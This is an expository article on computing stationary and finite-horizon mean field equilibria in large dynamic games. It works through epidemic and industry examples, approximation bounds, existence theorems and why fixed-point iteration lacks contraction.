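# Computing mean field equilibria in large dynamic games: nonlinearity, missing contraction, and the methods that work without it

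## Large dynamic games and the mean field equilibrium

A mean field equilibrium is a solution concept for dynamic games with a very large number of players. Each player has a state that changes over time, such as a firm's capacity, a household's savings or a driver's position in a city, and earns rewards that depend on what the other players do. Tracking each rival separately becomes hopeless once there are more than a handful. The mean field approach instead tracks the distribution of the population over states. Each player responds to that distribution, and in equilibrium the players' combined responses reproduce it. The name comes from statistical physics, where an average field replaces the separate forces that many particles exert on one.

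Economists use the mean field equilibrium to study industries, household saving and online marketplaces, and engineers use it for traffic, crowds and energy systems. It makes games with thousands of players small enough to write down and analyze. The equilibrium is hard to compute, however, because the best policy depends on the population, which itself depends on the policy. Light (2026), in *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Low-Dimensional Interactions*, attributes the difficulty to the equations in typical applications, which are nonlinear and lack the contraction property that would make the standard iterative methods converge.

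### One player: the Markov decision problem

Suppose a single firm has no rivals. Its state x is its capacity, which can take 40 levels. Each period the firm picks an action a, such as how much to invest, and receives a reward r(x, a), its profit less the cost of the investment. It then moves to a new state y with probability P(y | x, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, which is what "Markov" means. The firm discounts the future by a factor β between 0 and 1, so a reward t periods away is multiplied by β^t. A policy σ gives the probability of each action in each state, and the Markov decision problem is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted reward.

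The standard solution works through the value function V(x), the most the firm can expect to earn from state x onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(x) = max over a of { r(x, a) + β Σ_y P(y | x, a) V(y) }

The value of a state is the largest sum the firm can achieve of today's reward and the discounted value of tomorrow's state. An action that attains this maximum is optimal, so knowing V is enough to find an optimal policy. To find V, one can put any guess into the right-hand side and repeat with the result. This works because the right-hand side is a contraction, a map that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor below one, here β. With β = 0.95, the error falls by a factor of a thousand in about 135 rounds, which is a trivial computation for 40 states.

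### Many players, and a count of the states

When 20 such firms sell in the same market, each firm's profit depends on the capacities of all of them. The traditional benchmark is the Markov perfect equilibrium (MPE). In an MPE, each firm's policy takes the current states of all firms as its input and is optimal at every possible combination of states, given the other firms' policies. Much of the empirical work on industry dynamics builds on a 1995 model of this kind by Ericson and Pakes, in which firms invest, enter and leave.

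The difficulty is the number of joint states. Twenty firms with 40 capacity levels each have 40^20 of them, about 10^32. If the firms are interchangeable, most of these are redundant, because a firm only needs to know how many rivals are at each level, not which ones. There are C(59, 20) ways to distribute 20 anonymous firms over 40 levels, or roughly 2.8 × 10^15. Storing one eight-byte number for each would take about 22 million gigabytes. This is consistent with *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2008), which gives an estimate of more than 20 million gigabytes for storing the policy in an industry of this size.

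Anonymity greatly reduces the number of states, but not enough. With three firms there are 11,480 anonymous states, which is manageable, but with a hundred there are about 5 × 10^34. Computation time is a problem as well as memory. With twenty firms, if each firm's capacity can rise by one level, stay the same or fall by one, the expectation in a single firm's Bellman equation runs over 3^20 joint moves, about 3.5 billion before merging duplicates. The computer has to evaluate that expectation at every state. Weintraub and his coauthors observe that, in practice, researchers confined themselves to industries with just a few firms and often chose the details of their models as much for computational as for economic reasons. There is also a behavioral objection, since it is hard to believe that a shopkeeper bases her orders on the exact stock of each of five hundred competitors.

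### The two conditions of a mean field equilibrium

The mean field model assumes a continuum of identical players, so no single player affects the population as a whole. Let s(x) be the share of players in state x. In many applications, s matters to a player only through a few aggregate numbers, such as total output or average wealth. These numbers are called the interaction, written m = M(s). Rewards are then r(x, a, m) and transition probabilities are P(y | x, a, m). While m stays fixed, each player faces an ordinary Markov decision problem over that player's own states. In the industry above, this problem has 40 states, whatever the number of firms.

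Light defines a stationary mean field equilibrium (MFE) as a policy σ and a population distribution s that satisfy two conditions together.

- Optimality: σ solves the player's Markov decision problem when the interaction stays at m = M(s) forever.
- Consistency: s is an invariant distribution under σ, meaning that if all players follow σ and the population starts at s, it is still at s one period later. In symbols, s(y) = Σ_x Σ_a s(x) σ(a | x) P(y | x, a, m) for every state y.

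Individual players keep moving between states. What stands still is the share of the population in each state.

A small epidemic model illustrates the two conditions. It is one of the examples in Guo and Laurière's *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026). Each player is either susceptible or infected, and every period she either socializes or keeps her distance. Suppose that distancing costs 0.3 per period, being infected costs 1, and β is 0.9. A susceptible player who socializes catches the disease with probability 0.8 × m, where m is the infected share of the population, and one who keeps her distance never catches it. Infected players recover with probability 0.4 per period and gain nothing by distancing, so only susceptible players have a real decision to make.

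If everyone socializes, the infected share settles at one half, where new infections balance recoveries. This population is consistent with the policy, but the policy is not optimal: at m = 0.5 the risk is so high that a susceptible player does better to stay at home. If all the susceptible stayed at home, the disease would die out, and then staying at home would be a pointless expense. The equilibrium with the disease present lies in between, at an infected share of about 27 percent. There a socializing player runs a risk of 0.22 per period, and the expected discounted loss from infection is exactly 0.3, the price of distancing. Susceptible players are therefore indifferent, and they socialize with probability 0.69, which is the one probability that keeps the infected share where it is. (The model has another equilibrium in which nobody is infected and everybody socializes, so an MFE need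 not be unique.)

Exploitability is one of two measures of how far a candidate is from equilibrium. It is the most a single player can gain by deviating while the population stays as it is, so it is zero in equilibrium. In the epidemic where everyone socializes and half the population is infected, a randomly chosen player who follows the common policy has an expected discounted payoff of −5.00. If she instead distances whenever she is susceptible, her expected payoff is −3.76, so the exploitability is 1.24.

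The residual measures the error in the aggregate. For a conjectured value m, it is m − F(m), where F(m) is the long-run aggregate that results when players respond optimally to m. At a conjectured infected share of 0.5, the best response is to stay at home, so F(m) is 0 and the residual is 0.5. At a conjecture of 0.2, everyone socializes, F(m) is about 0.29 and the residual is about −0.09. Exploitability is in units of payoff and the residual is in units of the aggregate, and a small value of one does not guarantee a small value of the other.

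Stationarity suits questions about the long run. It does not suit an evacuation, a rush hour or the aftermath of a policy change, where the interest lies in how the population moves. The finite-horizon version has a distribution s_t and a policy σ_t for each date t = 0, …, T, and the initial distribution s_0 is part of the data. Optimality means that the sequence of policies maximizes expected total reward against the whole path of distributions. Consistency means that the path is the one the policies generate from s_0:

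s_{t+1}(y) = Σ_x Σ_a s_t(x) σ_t(a | x) P_t(y | x, a, s_t)

The Bellman equation now runs backwards from the last date, while the population runs forwards from the first. Each computation needs the other's result as input. *Learning in Mean Field Games* (Laurière, Perrin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the best policy in this setting generally depends on the date, even when the reward and transition functions do not, because a player in the same state at two dates faces different populations.

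### Where the idea comes from

Games with a continuum of players predate the mean field literature. Aumann and Schmeidler studied them in the 1960s and 1970s, mostly as static games, and indexed the players by the points of an interval. The dynamic version goes back to Jovanovic and Rosenthal's *Anonymous Sequential Games* (1986), a working paper published in a journal in 1988. They proved that an equilibrium exists when the distribution of players' characteristics evolves without randomness, a case Bergin and Bernhardt (1989) call "no aggregate uncertainty". Bergin and Bernhardt then extended the existence theorem to populations subject to common shocks. Hopenhayn's 1992 model of an industry with infinitely many small firms and a constant distribution of firm types belongs to the same line of work.

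The name and most of the mathematics came later, from outside economics. Huang, Malhamé and Caines, working in control engineering, published their theory in 2006 and called the principle "Nash certainty equivalence". Lasry and Lions arrived at the same idea at about the same time, set it out in full in 2007, and named it mean field games. In continuous time, two coupled differential equations describe their equilibrium, one running backwards for the value function and one running forwards for the distribution. The gain over the older continuum games was partly technical. Defining a separate random process for each of a continuum of players raises measurability problems. Laurière and colleagues stress that the mean field formulation avoids these problems because it needs only one representative player and a distribution.

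Weintraub and colleagues developed a close relative of the MFE to fit models to real industries, which have a finite number of firms, each with a visible market share. In their "oblivious equilibrium", a firm considers only its own state and the long-run average state of the industry, ignoring its competitors' current states. The model also determines the number of firms, since new firms enter until the expected value of entry no longer exceeds its cost. If λ firms enter per period on average, the expected number at quality level x is λ times the expected number of periods an entrant spends at x before leaving. Firms optimize against these averages, which follow from the firms' policy, as in a stationary MFE. However, the actual industry keeps fluctuating around the average, and in the long run the number of firms at each level follows a Poisson distribution. Two years later, *Industry Dynamics*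 (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2010) showed that the oblivious equilibria of a finite model approach the stationary equilibria of the infinite one as the market grows, under a condition on large firms that comes up again below.

### Why it approximates the finite game

Real games have finitely many players, so the MFE is of interest mainly as an approximation. Two facts support the approximation. First, in a population of N players, one player who changes her state moves the distribution by an amount of order 1/N, so she loses little by treating the population as given. Second, random events that affect players independently average out. If each of 100 players were infected independently with probability 0.27, the infected share would typically differ from 27 percent by about 4.4 percentage points; with 10,000 players, it would differ by about 0.44 points. This averaging error shrinks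 like 1/√N, more slowly than 1/N, and it determines the convergence rate in most known bounds.

Players in a dynamic game are not quite independent, since they all react to the same population. The proofs therefore first have to show that this dependence fades as N grows, a property called propagation of chaos. If the actual population stays near the mean field path, every policy, including the best deviation, earns nearly the same in the finite game as in the mean field game. No deviation from the equilibrium policy is profitable in the mean field game, so when all N players use that policy, they are in an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone.

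This argument shows that an MFE policy is nearly an equilibrium of the finite game. It does not show that every equilibrium of the finite game looks like an MFE, and Guo and Laurière point to published counterexamples to that converse. Their own theorem covers finite-horizon games in which transitions do not depend on the population and rewards depend on it continuously. In these games, for any ε, the MFE policy is an ε-Nash equilibrium once N is large enough, but only against deviations to policies that depend on the date and the player's own state. The theorem does not give a rate at which ε shrinks as N grows.

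### The light-tail condition

The result of Weintraub and colleagues is stronger in this respect, because their deviating firm may observe the entire industry. They show that, under their conditions, a firm's expected gain from switching from its oblivious strategy to the best strategy that tracks every competitor goes to zero as the market grows. The expectation weights industry states by how often they occur. This weighting is necessary because an oblivious firm may make poor decisions in states far from the average, and the approximation holds because such states are rare.

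This takes more than a growing number of firms. If one firm dominates the market, as in their example of Microsoft in software, its fortunes do not average out, and a rival who ignores them will do badly however many small firms there are. Their light-tail condition excludes this case. Let g(x) be the largest relative change in any firm's profit per unit of change in the fraction of firms at quality level x. Typically g rises with x, because bigger competitors reduce a firm's profit more. The condition is that for every ε > 0 there is a quality level z, the same for all market sizes, such that firms above z contribute at most ε to the average of g.

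In the standard logit model of demand with price competition, g(x) is proportional to x raised to the power θ, where θ measures how strongly consumers value quality. When θ is below one, it is enough for average quality to stay bounded as the market grows, which allows fairly unequal industries. A log-normal distribution of firm quality with bounded parameters meets this requirement. A sequence of distributions that approaches a Pareto distribution with parameter one does not, because the limit has an infinite mean.

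A limit theorem does not establish how many firms a given industry needs for the approximation to be accurate. The working-paper version of *Markov Perfect Industry Dynamics with Many Firms* (Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, 2005) reported useful approximations for industries with hundreds of firms and in some cases with tens. The published article cites companion computations with a wider range of results. In one example the approximation worked although the four largest firms held close to 100 percent of the market, and in another it failed until there were more than a thousand firms. The number of firms is therefore a poor guide to accuracy, since concentration and the kind of competition matter at least as much. It is probably sensible to compute an error bound for the model at hand, as Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy recommend.

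### How many players are enough

For models with finitely many states and Lipschitz rewards and transitions (a small change in the population changes them by at most a constant times its size), Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, put explicit numbers on the approximation. Everything turns on a constant L, which bounds how much one period of play can magnify a difference between two population distributions when the policy is the same. For a game that lasts H periods, they show that a player in the finite game can gain at most an amount of order

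H² (1 − L^H) / ((1 − L) √N)

by deviating from the MFE policy, and of order H³/√N when L = 1. The case L = 1 covers all games in which the population affects rewards but not transitions. There the bound grows only polynomially with the horizon, and the familiar 1/√N is an honest description.

With L above one, the factor L^H dominates the bound. If L = 2, each additional period roughly doubles the bound, and it takes four times as many players to bring it back down. This is only an upper bound, but Yardim and colleagues also construct a game in which players do gain a lot by deviating from the mean field policy. It has six states and two actions. Players start on the left or on the right with equal probability, and in the mean field game the population splits evenly between the two sides at every even date. With N players, the initial split differs from one half by roughly 1/√N. The transition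 probabilities react steeply to the split, so the imbalance grows by a constant factor every two periods. After on the order of log N periods, all players are on the same side. The mean field policy is optimal for an even split, so it then loses a fixed amount per period. Unless N is at least of order 2^H, the gain from deviating is proportional to H, which is the largest possible up to a constant factor. With thirty periods, that means roughly a billion players. Their proof suggests that the finite game has another simple policy, the same at every date, from which players gain little per period by deviating when the horizon is long. The mean field equation does not lead to this near-equilibrium.

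Stationary equilibria show the same divide. If the population dynamics never magnify differences, the gain from deviating is at most of order (1 − β)^(−3)/√N. The factor (1 − β)^(−3) is large, 1,000 at β = 0.9 and a million at β = 0.99, but the bound still shrinks at the usual 1/√N rate. Without that restriction, the rate can be slower. For any β above 1/√2, about 0.71, Yardim and his coauthors give examples of games in which the gain is at least of order N^(−log₂(1/β)). At β = 0.9 the exponent is −0.15, so halving this lower bound takes about 96 times as many players, compared with four times as many at a 1/√N rate. At β = 0.95 it takes nearly 12,000 times as many.

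These are worst cases, and the authors built them to be unstable. Many economic models have the opposite tendency, because congestion and competition push a population back toward its average. Still, the construction identifies what to check before trusting an MFE as a forecast of a finite game: whether a small accidental imbalance in the population dies out or feeds on itself. (They prove, too, that computing an equilibrium under Lipschitz assumptions alone is intractable in general, by the usual conjecture in complexity theory.)

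All of these bounds concern expected gains, and an average over players' starting positions can miss a few players with a lot to gain. Huang, Malhamé and Caines showed that the gain in continuous-time games is of order 1/√N, and later work refined the result, but nearly always in this averaged sense. *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026) addresses this limitation for a one-period model and a class of continuous-time models. It proves that the largest gain over all players goes to zero, uniformly over initial states, if the dynamics respond to the population in a strongly Lipschitz way. Under the more common Lipschitz condition, the same holds for all players whose initial state lies within a certain distance of the origin. This distance grows as a power of the number of players, so it eventually includes nearly all of them. The paper gives no convergence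 rate. The improvement matters where states are unbounded, as with wealth. Djete and Touzi note that their uniform notion coincides with the earlier ones on a compact state space, and so in any model with finitely many states.

### What the concept leaves out

An MFE cannot represent a player who matters individually. The light-tail condition makes this limitation explicit for industries, but it also applies to a central bank among households or a platform among its sellers. Weintraub and his coauthors proposed an extension in which every firm monitors a short list of dominant firms and treats the rest as an average. Mean field theorists study "major-minor" games, which divide players in a similar way. Both approaches restore some of the states that an MFE drops, and they require correspondingly more computation.

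The concept also leaves out collusion. Firms can sustain high prices or low investment by threatening to punish any firm that deviates, but this requires them to notice a deviation and react to it, and in an MFE firms don't react to any individual competitor. Weintraub and his coauthors suggest interpreting the oblivious equilibrium, at least heuristically, as a way to select the non-collusive equilibria from the Markov perfect ones. That selection is probably right for a market with a thousand sellers, but in a market with five it assumes away the possibility of collusion, which a competition authority would want to investigate.

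The stationary form also leaves out common shocks, which hit all players at once, such as a recession, a jump in the oil price or a new tax. Averaging removes randomness only when it affects players independently, so common shocks move the population distribution at random however many players there are. The approximation theorem of Weintraub and colleagues does not hold under such shocks, which is why their model excludes them. A finite-horizon MFE can follow the population after a single unexpected shock, since the path of distributions may start anywhere. If shocks keep arriving, players must again condition on the population distribution, so the distribution, a list of 40 shares in the industry above, becomes part of each player's state. Economists have long dealt with this by letting players track a few summary statistics instead. Weintraub and his coauthors considered doing so for their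 industry model, but they report that they could not prove that the resulting behavior would be close to a Markov perfect equilibrium.

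## The equilibrium map: where it is nonlinear and when it is a contraction

The two conditions of a stationary MFE combine into the single equation F(m) = m, where the equilibrium map F gives the long-run aggregate that results when players respond optimally to a conjectured aggregate m. The obvious way to find an equilibrium is fixed-point iteration, which starts with a guess m, computes F(m), and uses the result as the next guess. Whether the guesses converge depends on the shape of F.

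In the setting of Light, one evaluation of F takes five steps:

1. Solve the Bellman equation with m held fixed, which gives the value V(x, m) of every state.
2. Find the best actions in every state and select a policy σ from them.
3. Build the transition matrix L(x, y) = Σ_a σ(a | x) P(y | x, a, m), the probability of moving from x to y under that policy.
4. Compute the distribution s that L leaves unchanged.
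5. Read off the aggregate, F(m) = M(s).

None of these steps is hard with 40 states. The iteration's behavior depends on how far the output moves when m moves, and some steps contribute much more to that movement than others.

### From a conjecture to a response

The epidemic model from the previous section is small enough to work through in full. A susceptible player who socializes catches the disease with probability 0.8m. Distancing costs 0.3 per period, being infected costs 1, infected players recover with probability 0.4, and β is 0.9.

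With m fixed, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is a β-contraction, whatever the value of m. If two guesses for the value function differ by at most d in every state, then the payoffs they imply for any action differ by at most βd, and so do the payoffs of the best action. Taking a maximum is not a linear operation, but here it does no harm. In the epidemic, the value of being susceptible comes out as

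V(m) = −7.2m / (0.46 + 0.72m) for m up to 0.274, and V(m) = −3 above that.

Above the threshold the player keeps her distance in every period, at a total discounted cost of 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3. The value has a kink at 0.274 but no jump, because the larger of two continuous functions is continuous. It can still be very sensitive to m, because a change in m affects the payoff in every future period. If the reward changes by δ in each period, the value can change by δ/(1 − β), which is ten times δ here. So the contraction in step 1 makes the Bellman equation easy to solve, but it does not make the combined five-step map a contraction in m.

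The sharpest nonlinearity enters in the second step. The payoffs of the two actions vary smoothly with m, but the better action switches abruptly. A susceptible player socializes with probability 1 when m is just below 0.274 and with probability 0 when it is just above. At the threshold, every probability is optimal. This jump would hardly matter in an ordinary decision problem, because near a tie the wrong action gives almost the same payoff. In a mean field game, however, the policy also determines the next population. *Learning in Discounted-cost and Average-cost Mean-field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2019) identifies this as the key difference from standard decision theory, so a proof of contraction has to bound the movement of the optimal policy as well as that of the value function.

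For fixed m, the transition matrix is linear in the policy, so mixing two policies half and half in every state averages their matrices. But m enters the matrix through both the policy and the transition probabilities P. In the epidemic, a susceptible player becomes infected with probability 0.8mφ, where φ is the probability of socializing, which also depends on m. In a model where rivals affect a firm's profits but not the success of its investment, m enters only through the policy.

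For a given transition matrix, the invariant distribution solves a system of linear equations. (Light assumes that the solution is unique, which rules out populations that split into groups that never mix.) But the solution is a nonlinear function of the matrix. If there are two states, and players move from the first to the second with probability p and back with probability q, the long-run share in the second state is p/(p + q). This share is very sensitive to p and q when both are small. When p = q = 0.01, it is one half. Raising p to 0.02 raises it to two thirds, so a change of one percentage point in one transition probability moves a sixth of the population.

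The last step is often harmless, because many aggregates are averages and therefore linear in s. For the epidemic, where m is simply the infected share, the five steps give

F(m) = 2m / (2m + 1) for m below 0.274, and F(m) = 0 above.

A contraction on an interval has no jumps, and the absolute value of its slope stays below some constant less than one. This map violates both requirements. At m = 0.274 it drops from 0.354 to 0 because the policy switches. Near m = 0 its slope is 2, so a conjectured infected share of 1 percent produces one of almost 2 percent. Because the policy does not change there, this expansion comes entirely from the transitions.

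Researchers use several versions of the map. A common one, which Light also describes, moves the population forward by a single period instead of letting it settle. In the epidemic with everyone socializing, this version sends m to 1.4m − 0.8m², so its slope at zero is 1.4 instead of 2. At the threshold, its value drops from 0.32 to 0.16. In the finite-horizon game, the map takes a path of distributions, computes the best policy for every date, and runs the population forward under that policy. All versions have the equilibria as their fixed points, but their slopes differ, so iterating one version can converge where iterating another does not.

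### Existence theorems

Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point for every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself. In one dimension, if F maps the interval [a, b] into itself, the residual m − F(m) is at most zero at a and at least zero at b, so by continuity it is zero somewhere in [a, b]. The epidemic map is not continuous, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Kakutani's theorem covers this case because it allows a map to return a set of responses instead of a single one. At m = 0.274 every probability of socializing is optimal, so the possible long-run infected shares form the whole interval from 0 to 0.354, which contains the equilibrium, 0.274. The theorem requires the set of responses to be nonempty and convex, and limits of best responses to be best responses to the limit.

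Guo and Laurière verify these requirements for finite-horizon games with finitely many states and actions. With finitely many actions, some action is always best, and any mixture of best actions is also best. If rewards and transitions are continuous in the population, so are the payoffs of the actions, and an action that is best along a convergent sequence of populations is still best at the limit. Continuity is therefore enough for at least one equilibrium to exist in these games. In stationary models, one must also show that every policy has a population consistent with it, which Anahtarci and his coauthors do with a second application of Kakutani's theorem. Light proves existence for unbounded states, such as wealth, when the population matters only through a few aggregates. His conditions include a common bound on the moments of the long-run distributions, which prevents the population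 from drifting to infinity.

These theorems don't provide a sequence of guesses that leads to the fixed point. The map a computer evaluates also differs from the set-valued map, because a program has to choose how to handle tied best actions. In the epidemic equilibrium, susceptible players socialize with probability 0.69. A program that always takes the first of several best actions would return an infected share of either 0.354 or 0 at the threshold, depending on which action is listed first. A program that splits evenly between the two actions would return 0.215. Neither program would stay at the equilibrium share of 0.274, even if it started there.

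*Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cui and Koeppl, 2021) gives an even simpler example. A large population chooses between left and right, and each player pays a penalty proportional to the share of players on her side. In equilibrium, each player chooses each side with probability one half. No deterministic policy is an equilibrium, so a rule that selects only deterministic policies cannot produce an equilibrium.

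### What Banach's theorem requires

Banach's theorem requires the map to be a contraction, which is a stronger condition than continuity. A map on a complete space, such as the space of population distributions, is a contraction if it reduces the distance between any two points to at most c times its original value, for some fixed c < 1. Such a map has exactly one fixed point, and iteration from any starting point converges to it. After k rounds, the error is at most c^k times the initial error.

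To apply the theorem to the finite-horizon game, Guo and Laurière split the equilibrium map into two parts. The best response turns a conjectured population path into a policy, and the population flow turns a policy into a path. Distance here means the largest difference in any single probability or population share. If the best response has Lipschitz constant L_BR, it changes by at most L_BR per unit change in the path, and L_flow does the same for the flow. The combined map is a contraction if

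L_BR × L_flow < 1.

For a game with dates 0 to T they prove that the flow has Lipschitz constant

L_flow = Σ_{k=0}^{T} (L_P + |S||A|)^k,

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and L_P measures how strongly the transitions depend on the population.

This condition is very demanding even in a tiny game. With two states, two actions, T = 5 and transitions that do not depend on the population, the sum is 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365. The condition then requires the best response to move by less than 1/1,365 per unit change in the population. Since no share can change by more than one, the probabilities in the policy could vary by less than 0.00073 across all possible populations, so players would have to ignore one another almost completely. With 40 states, three actions and T = 20, the sum is about 4 × 10^41.

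Most of the condition's strictness comes from the method of proof. The bound adds up the errors in all four state-action pairs every period, but one state can only gain the players that the other loses. In the two-state game, changing the policy by δ moves at most a further share δ of the population from one state to the other each period. After five periods the shares differ by at most 5δ, and the change in the last action adds at most another δ. The flow constant is therefore at most 6, and the condition relaxes to L_BR < 1/6. Guo and Laurière call their condition restrictive. They add that contraction proofs often need a short horizon or small constants, but that in some continuous-time models extra structure removes the limit on the horizon.

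### Smoothness, strong concavity and weak interaction

The sensitivity of the best response is therefore crucial, and the literature has handled it in two ways. One is to assume that it is small enough. According to Anahtarci and his coauthors, *Learning Mean-Field Games* (Guo, Hu, Xu and Zhang, 2019) does this, since its convergence analysis for finitely many states and actions relies on contraction assumptions about the operators in the algorithm. The drawback is that such an assumption concerns the solution of the players' problem, so an economist can't tell whether it holds just by inspecting the rewards and transition probabilities.

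The other way is to derive contraction from the rewards and transitions. Anahtarci and his coauthors do this for stationary games with continuous actions. Their paper on learning covers finitely many states, and *Value Iteration Algorithm for Mean-field Games* (Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi, 2019) covers more general state spaces. They use costs instead of rewards, so convexity in their papers corresponds to concavity of the rewards.

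They first require smoothness, meaning that rewards change by at most L₁, and transition probabilities by at most K₁, per unit change in the state, the action or the population. This limits how much the population can affect the value function. It also excludes rewards that jump at a threshold, such as a prize for firms above a certain rank in the industry.

Strong concavity limits how much a change in the population can move the policy. The actions must form a convex set, such as an interval of investment levels, and the payoff from an action (today's reward plus the discounted value of tomorrow's state) must curve downward with a curvature of at least ρ. For example, if the payoff is g·a − ρa²/2, the best action is a = g/ρ, so a change in the population that shifts the marginal payoff g by δ moves the best action by δ/ρ. This response becomes steeper as ρ approaches zero. At ρ = 0, with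 actions between 0 and 1, the best action jumps from one end of the interval to the other when g changes sign.

This requirement excludes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to enter a market, adopt a technology or stay at home during an epidemic. It is also stricter than requiring a concave reward, because the action affects tomorrow's state and the payoff must remain strongly concave for every value function within certain bounds. The transition probabilities must therefore be close to linear in the action, or the reward must have enough curvature to compensate.

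The remaining requirement is weak interaction, in the form of an inequality:

(3K₁/2)(1 + K_F/ρ) + K₁K_F L₁ / [ρ(1 − β)(1 − βK₁/2)] < 1.

K_F bounds how fast the marginal payoff of an action changes with the state, the population and the value function. The left-hand side comes from tracing a change δ in the population through one application of the map. This change alters the value of an action by at most L₁δ/[(1 − β)(1 − βK₁/2)]. The changes in value and population both shift the marginal payoffs, and the best action moves by at most K_F/ρ times the sum of the two changes. The next population then changes because the action and the transition probabilities have changed, and because part of the original difference carries over.

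The inequality is much harder to satisfy when players are more patient. With L₁ = ρ = 1, K_F = 0.5 and K₁ = 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.66 at β = 0.5 but 1.55 at β = 0.9. Most economic applications use a discount factor above 0.9, at least with annual or shorter periods.

The first term also requires K₁ to be below 2/3. In the paper on learning, any two different states are at distance one, so K₁ also bounds the difference between the next-period distributions of two players who start in different states and take the same action. These distributions must have more than two thirds of their probability in common for every pair of starting states. Firms with capacities 1 and 40 fail this test if capacity changes by at most one level per period, because their distributions do not overlap at all. The epidemic fails it too, since a susceptible player who distances stays healthy for certain, while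 an infected player who distances recovers with probability 0.4. The paper on value iteration uses a distance that accounts for how far apart two states are, which suits such models better, but it still requires strong concavity.

Anahtarci and his coauthors acknowledge these limits. They note that when the model is known, other iterations, such as Mann iteration (which averages old and new values), converge under weaker conditions. They need the contraction to bound the error of an algorithm that learns the equilibrium from samples.

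### Why a finite menu of policies rules out contraction

Many applied models have finitely many actions, either by nature or because the researcher has put a continuous choice on a grid. For such models with a finite horizon, Cui and Koeppl prove a negative result that does not depend on any constants. They use a rule that selects one optimal policy for every conjectured population path. If the rule selects only from a finite set of policies, the equilibrium map is either constant or not Lipschitz, and in the second case it cannot be a contraction.

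The usual rules satisfy the assumption. Taking the first best action in a list always gives a deterministic policy, and with two states, two actions and six dates there are only 2^12 = 4,096 deterministic policies. Splitting evenly among the best actions, the rule that Cui and Koeppl associate with Guo, Hu, Xu and Zhang, allows more policies, but still a finite number.

The proof takes four steps.

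1. The conjecture affects the resulting population path only through the selected policy. Finitely many policies produce finitely many paths. If the map is not constant, there are at least two different paths, and the smallest distance between any two different ones is some d > 0.
2. Choose two conjectures that lead to different paths, and call the distance between them D. Divide the straight line from one to the other into N equal steps. Every point on the line is a legitimate conjecture, because an average of two distributions is again a distribution.
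3. Since the two ends of the line lead to different paths, there must be two neighboring points that do so as well. These points are only D/N apart, but the paths they lead to are at least d apart.
4. If the map had a Lipschitz constant C, those two paths could be at most C·D/N apart. For N larger than C·D/d this is less than d, which is a contradiction. So no constant C exists.

Because N can be as large as we like, there are conjectures arbitrarily close to each other whose responses differ by at least d. The map therefore has a jump. Using a different norm would not remove it, because in finite dimensions a map that is Lipschitz in one norm is Lipschitz in every norm.

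The result also shows that Guo and Laurière's contraction theorem covers few games with finite actions. The theorem assumes a unique best response to every population. A unique best response must be deterministic, because whenever a mixture of two actions is optimal, each action is also optimal by itself. The best response therefore comes from a finite set, and by the argument above it can be Lipschitz only if it is the same for every population. Their example for the theorem is a game with a dominant action, and they acknowledge that best responses in finite models are generally not unique.

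The proof covers maps in which the conjecture matters only through the policy. In the stationary map F, the aggregate m also enters the transition probabilities directly, so F can take infinitely many values, as 2m/(2m + 1) does in the epidemic. F is still discontinuous wherever the selected policy switches between two policies with different long-run aggregates. A model can avoid these jumps with continuous actions and strong concavity, as above, or with choice probabilities that vary smoothly with payoffs, as under entropy regularization.

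### Contraction, convergence and uniqueness

If the equilibrium map is not a contraction, the iteration may still converge and the game may have only one equilibrium.

Whether a smooth map is a contraction can depend on how distance is measured. Suppose a model has two aggregates, and deviations (u, v) from equilibrium become (2v, u/8) in the next round. If distance is the larger of |u| and |v|, the map is not a contraction, because a deviation of (0, 1) becomes (2, 0). If distance is the larger of |u| and 4|v|, the same map halves every distance. Iteration converges whichever distance is used. A violated inequality like the one in the previous subsections may therefore result from the chosen norm or a loose bound, whereas a jump is a property of the map itself.

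Iterating a map can converge even when the map has jumps, as a comparison of three one-period games illustrates. The first is the left-or-right game. In the second, players choose between two standards, and the payoff advantage of standard A is its share of users minus 0.3. In the third, sellers set a price of 0, 1 or 2, and each wants to be as close as possible to one unit below the average price.

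| Game | Is the map a contraction? | Repeated best responses | Equilibrium populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left or right | No | Alternate forever from any uneven start | One: half on each side |
| Two standards | No | Settle after one round | Three: A's share is 0, 0.3 or 1 |
| Undercutting | No | Settle after at most two rounds | One: everyone charges 0 |

The best response jumps in all three games, at a share of one half in the first, a share of 0.3 in the second and an average price of 1.5 in the third. The iteration fails only in the first game. Cui and Koeppl state that the iteration can converge without a contraction, but they take the left-or-right game as a strong hint that it fails to converge in many finite games. This is plausible, but their theorem does not prove it.

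A contraction guarantees both convergence and uniqueness, so a game with several equilibria cannot have a contractive map. Guo and Laurière give an example in which animals gather for protection from predators. If several places are equally good, gathering at any one of them is an equilibrium.

Uniqueness can also follow from the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition, which requires rewards to fall, on average, where the population grows. Suppose this condition holds and transitions do not depend on the population. If there were two equilibria with different populations, each equilibrium's policy would do at least as well as the other's against its own population. Adding these two inequalities shows that rewards do not fall, on average, where one population exceeds the other, which contradicts the condition. This argument, which Guo and Laurière give in full, does not use iteration or require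 the best response to be continuous. The left-or-right game satisfies the condition because a side becomes less attractive as it fills up. Its equilibrium population is therefore unique, but repeated best responses never reach it unless they start there.

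## How repeated best responses fail, and how hard the general problem is

Fixed-point iteration can fail even when the equilibrium map is smooth and has only one fixed point. Light gives an example with two states and a single action, so players have nothing to decide. Each period, every player moves to state 1 with a probability equal to the share of the population in state 2. If the share in state 1 starts at q, it is 1 − q after one period and q again after two. Starting from 0.7, it alternates between 0.7 and 0.3 forever. The only equilibrium is an even split, which the iteration reaches only if it starts there.

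If m is the share of players in state 2, the equilibrium map is F(m) = 1 − m. This map leaves the distance between two conjectures unchanged, so it is not a contraction. Because the players have no choices, the iteration also describes what the population would do. In most models, each round instead replaces one conjecture about the long run with another, so a cycle in the computation does not predict a cycle in the market.

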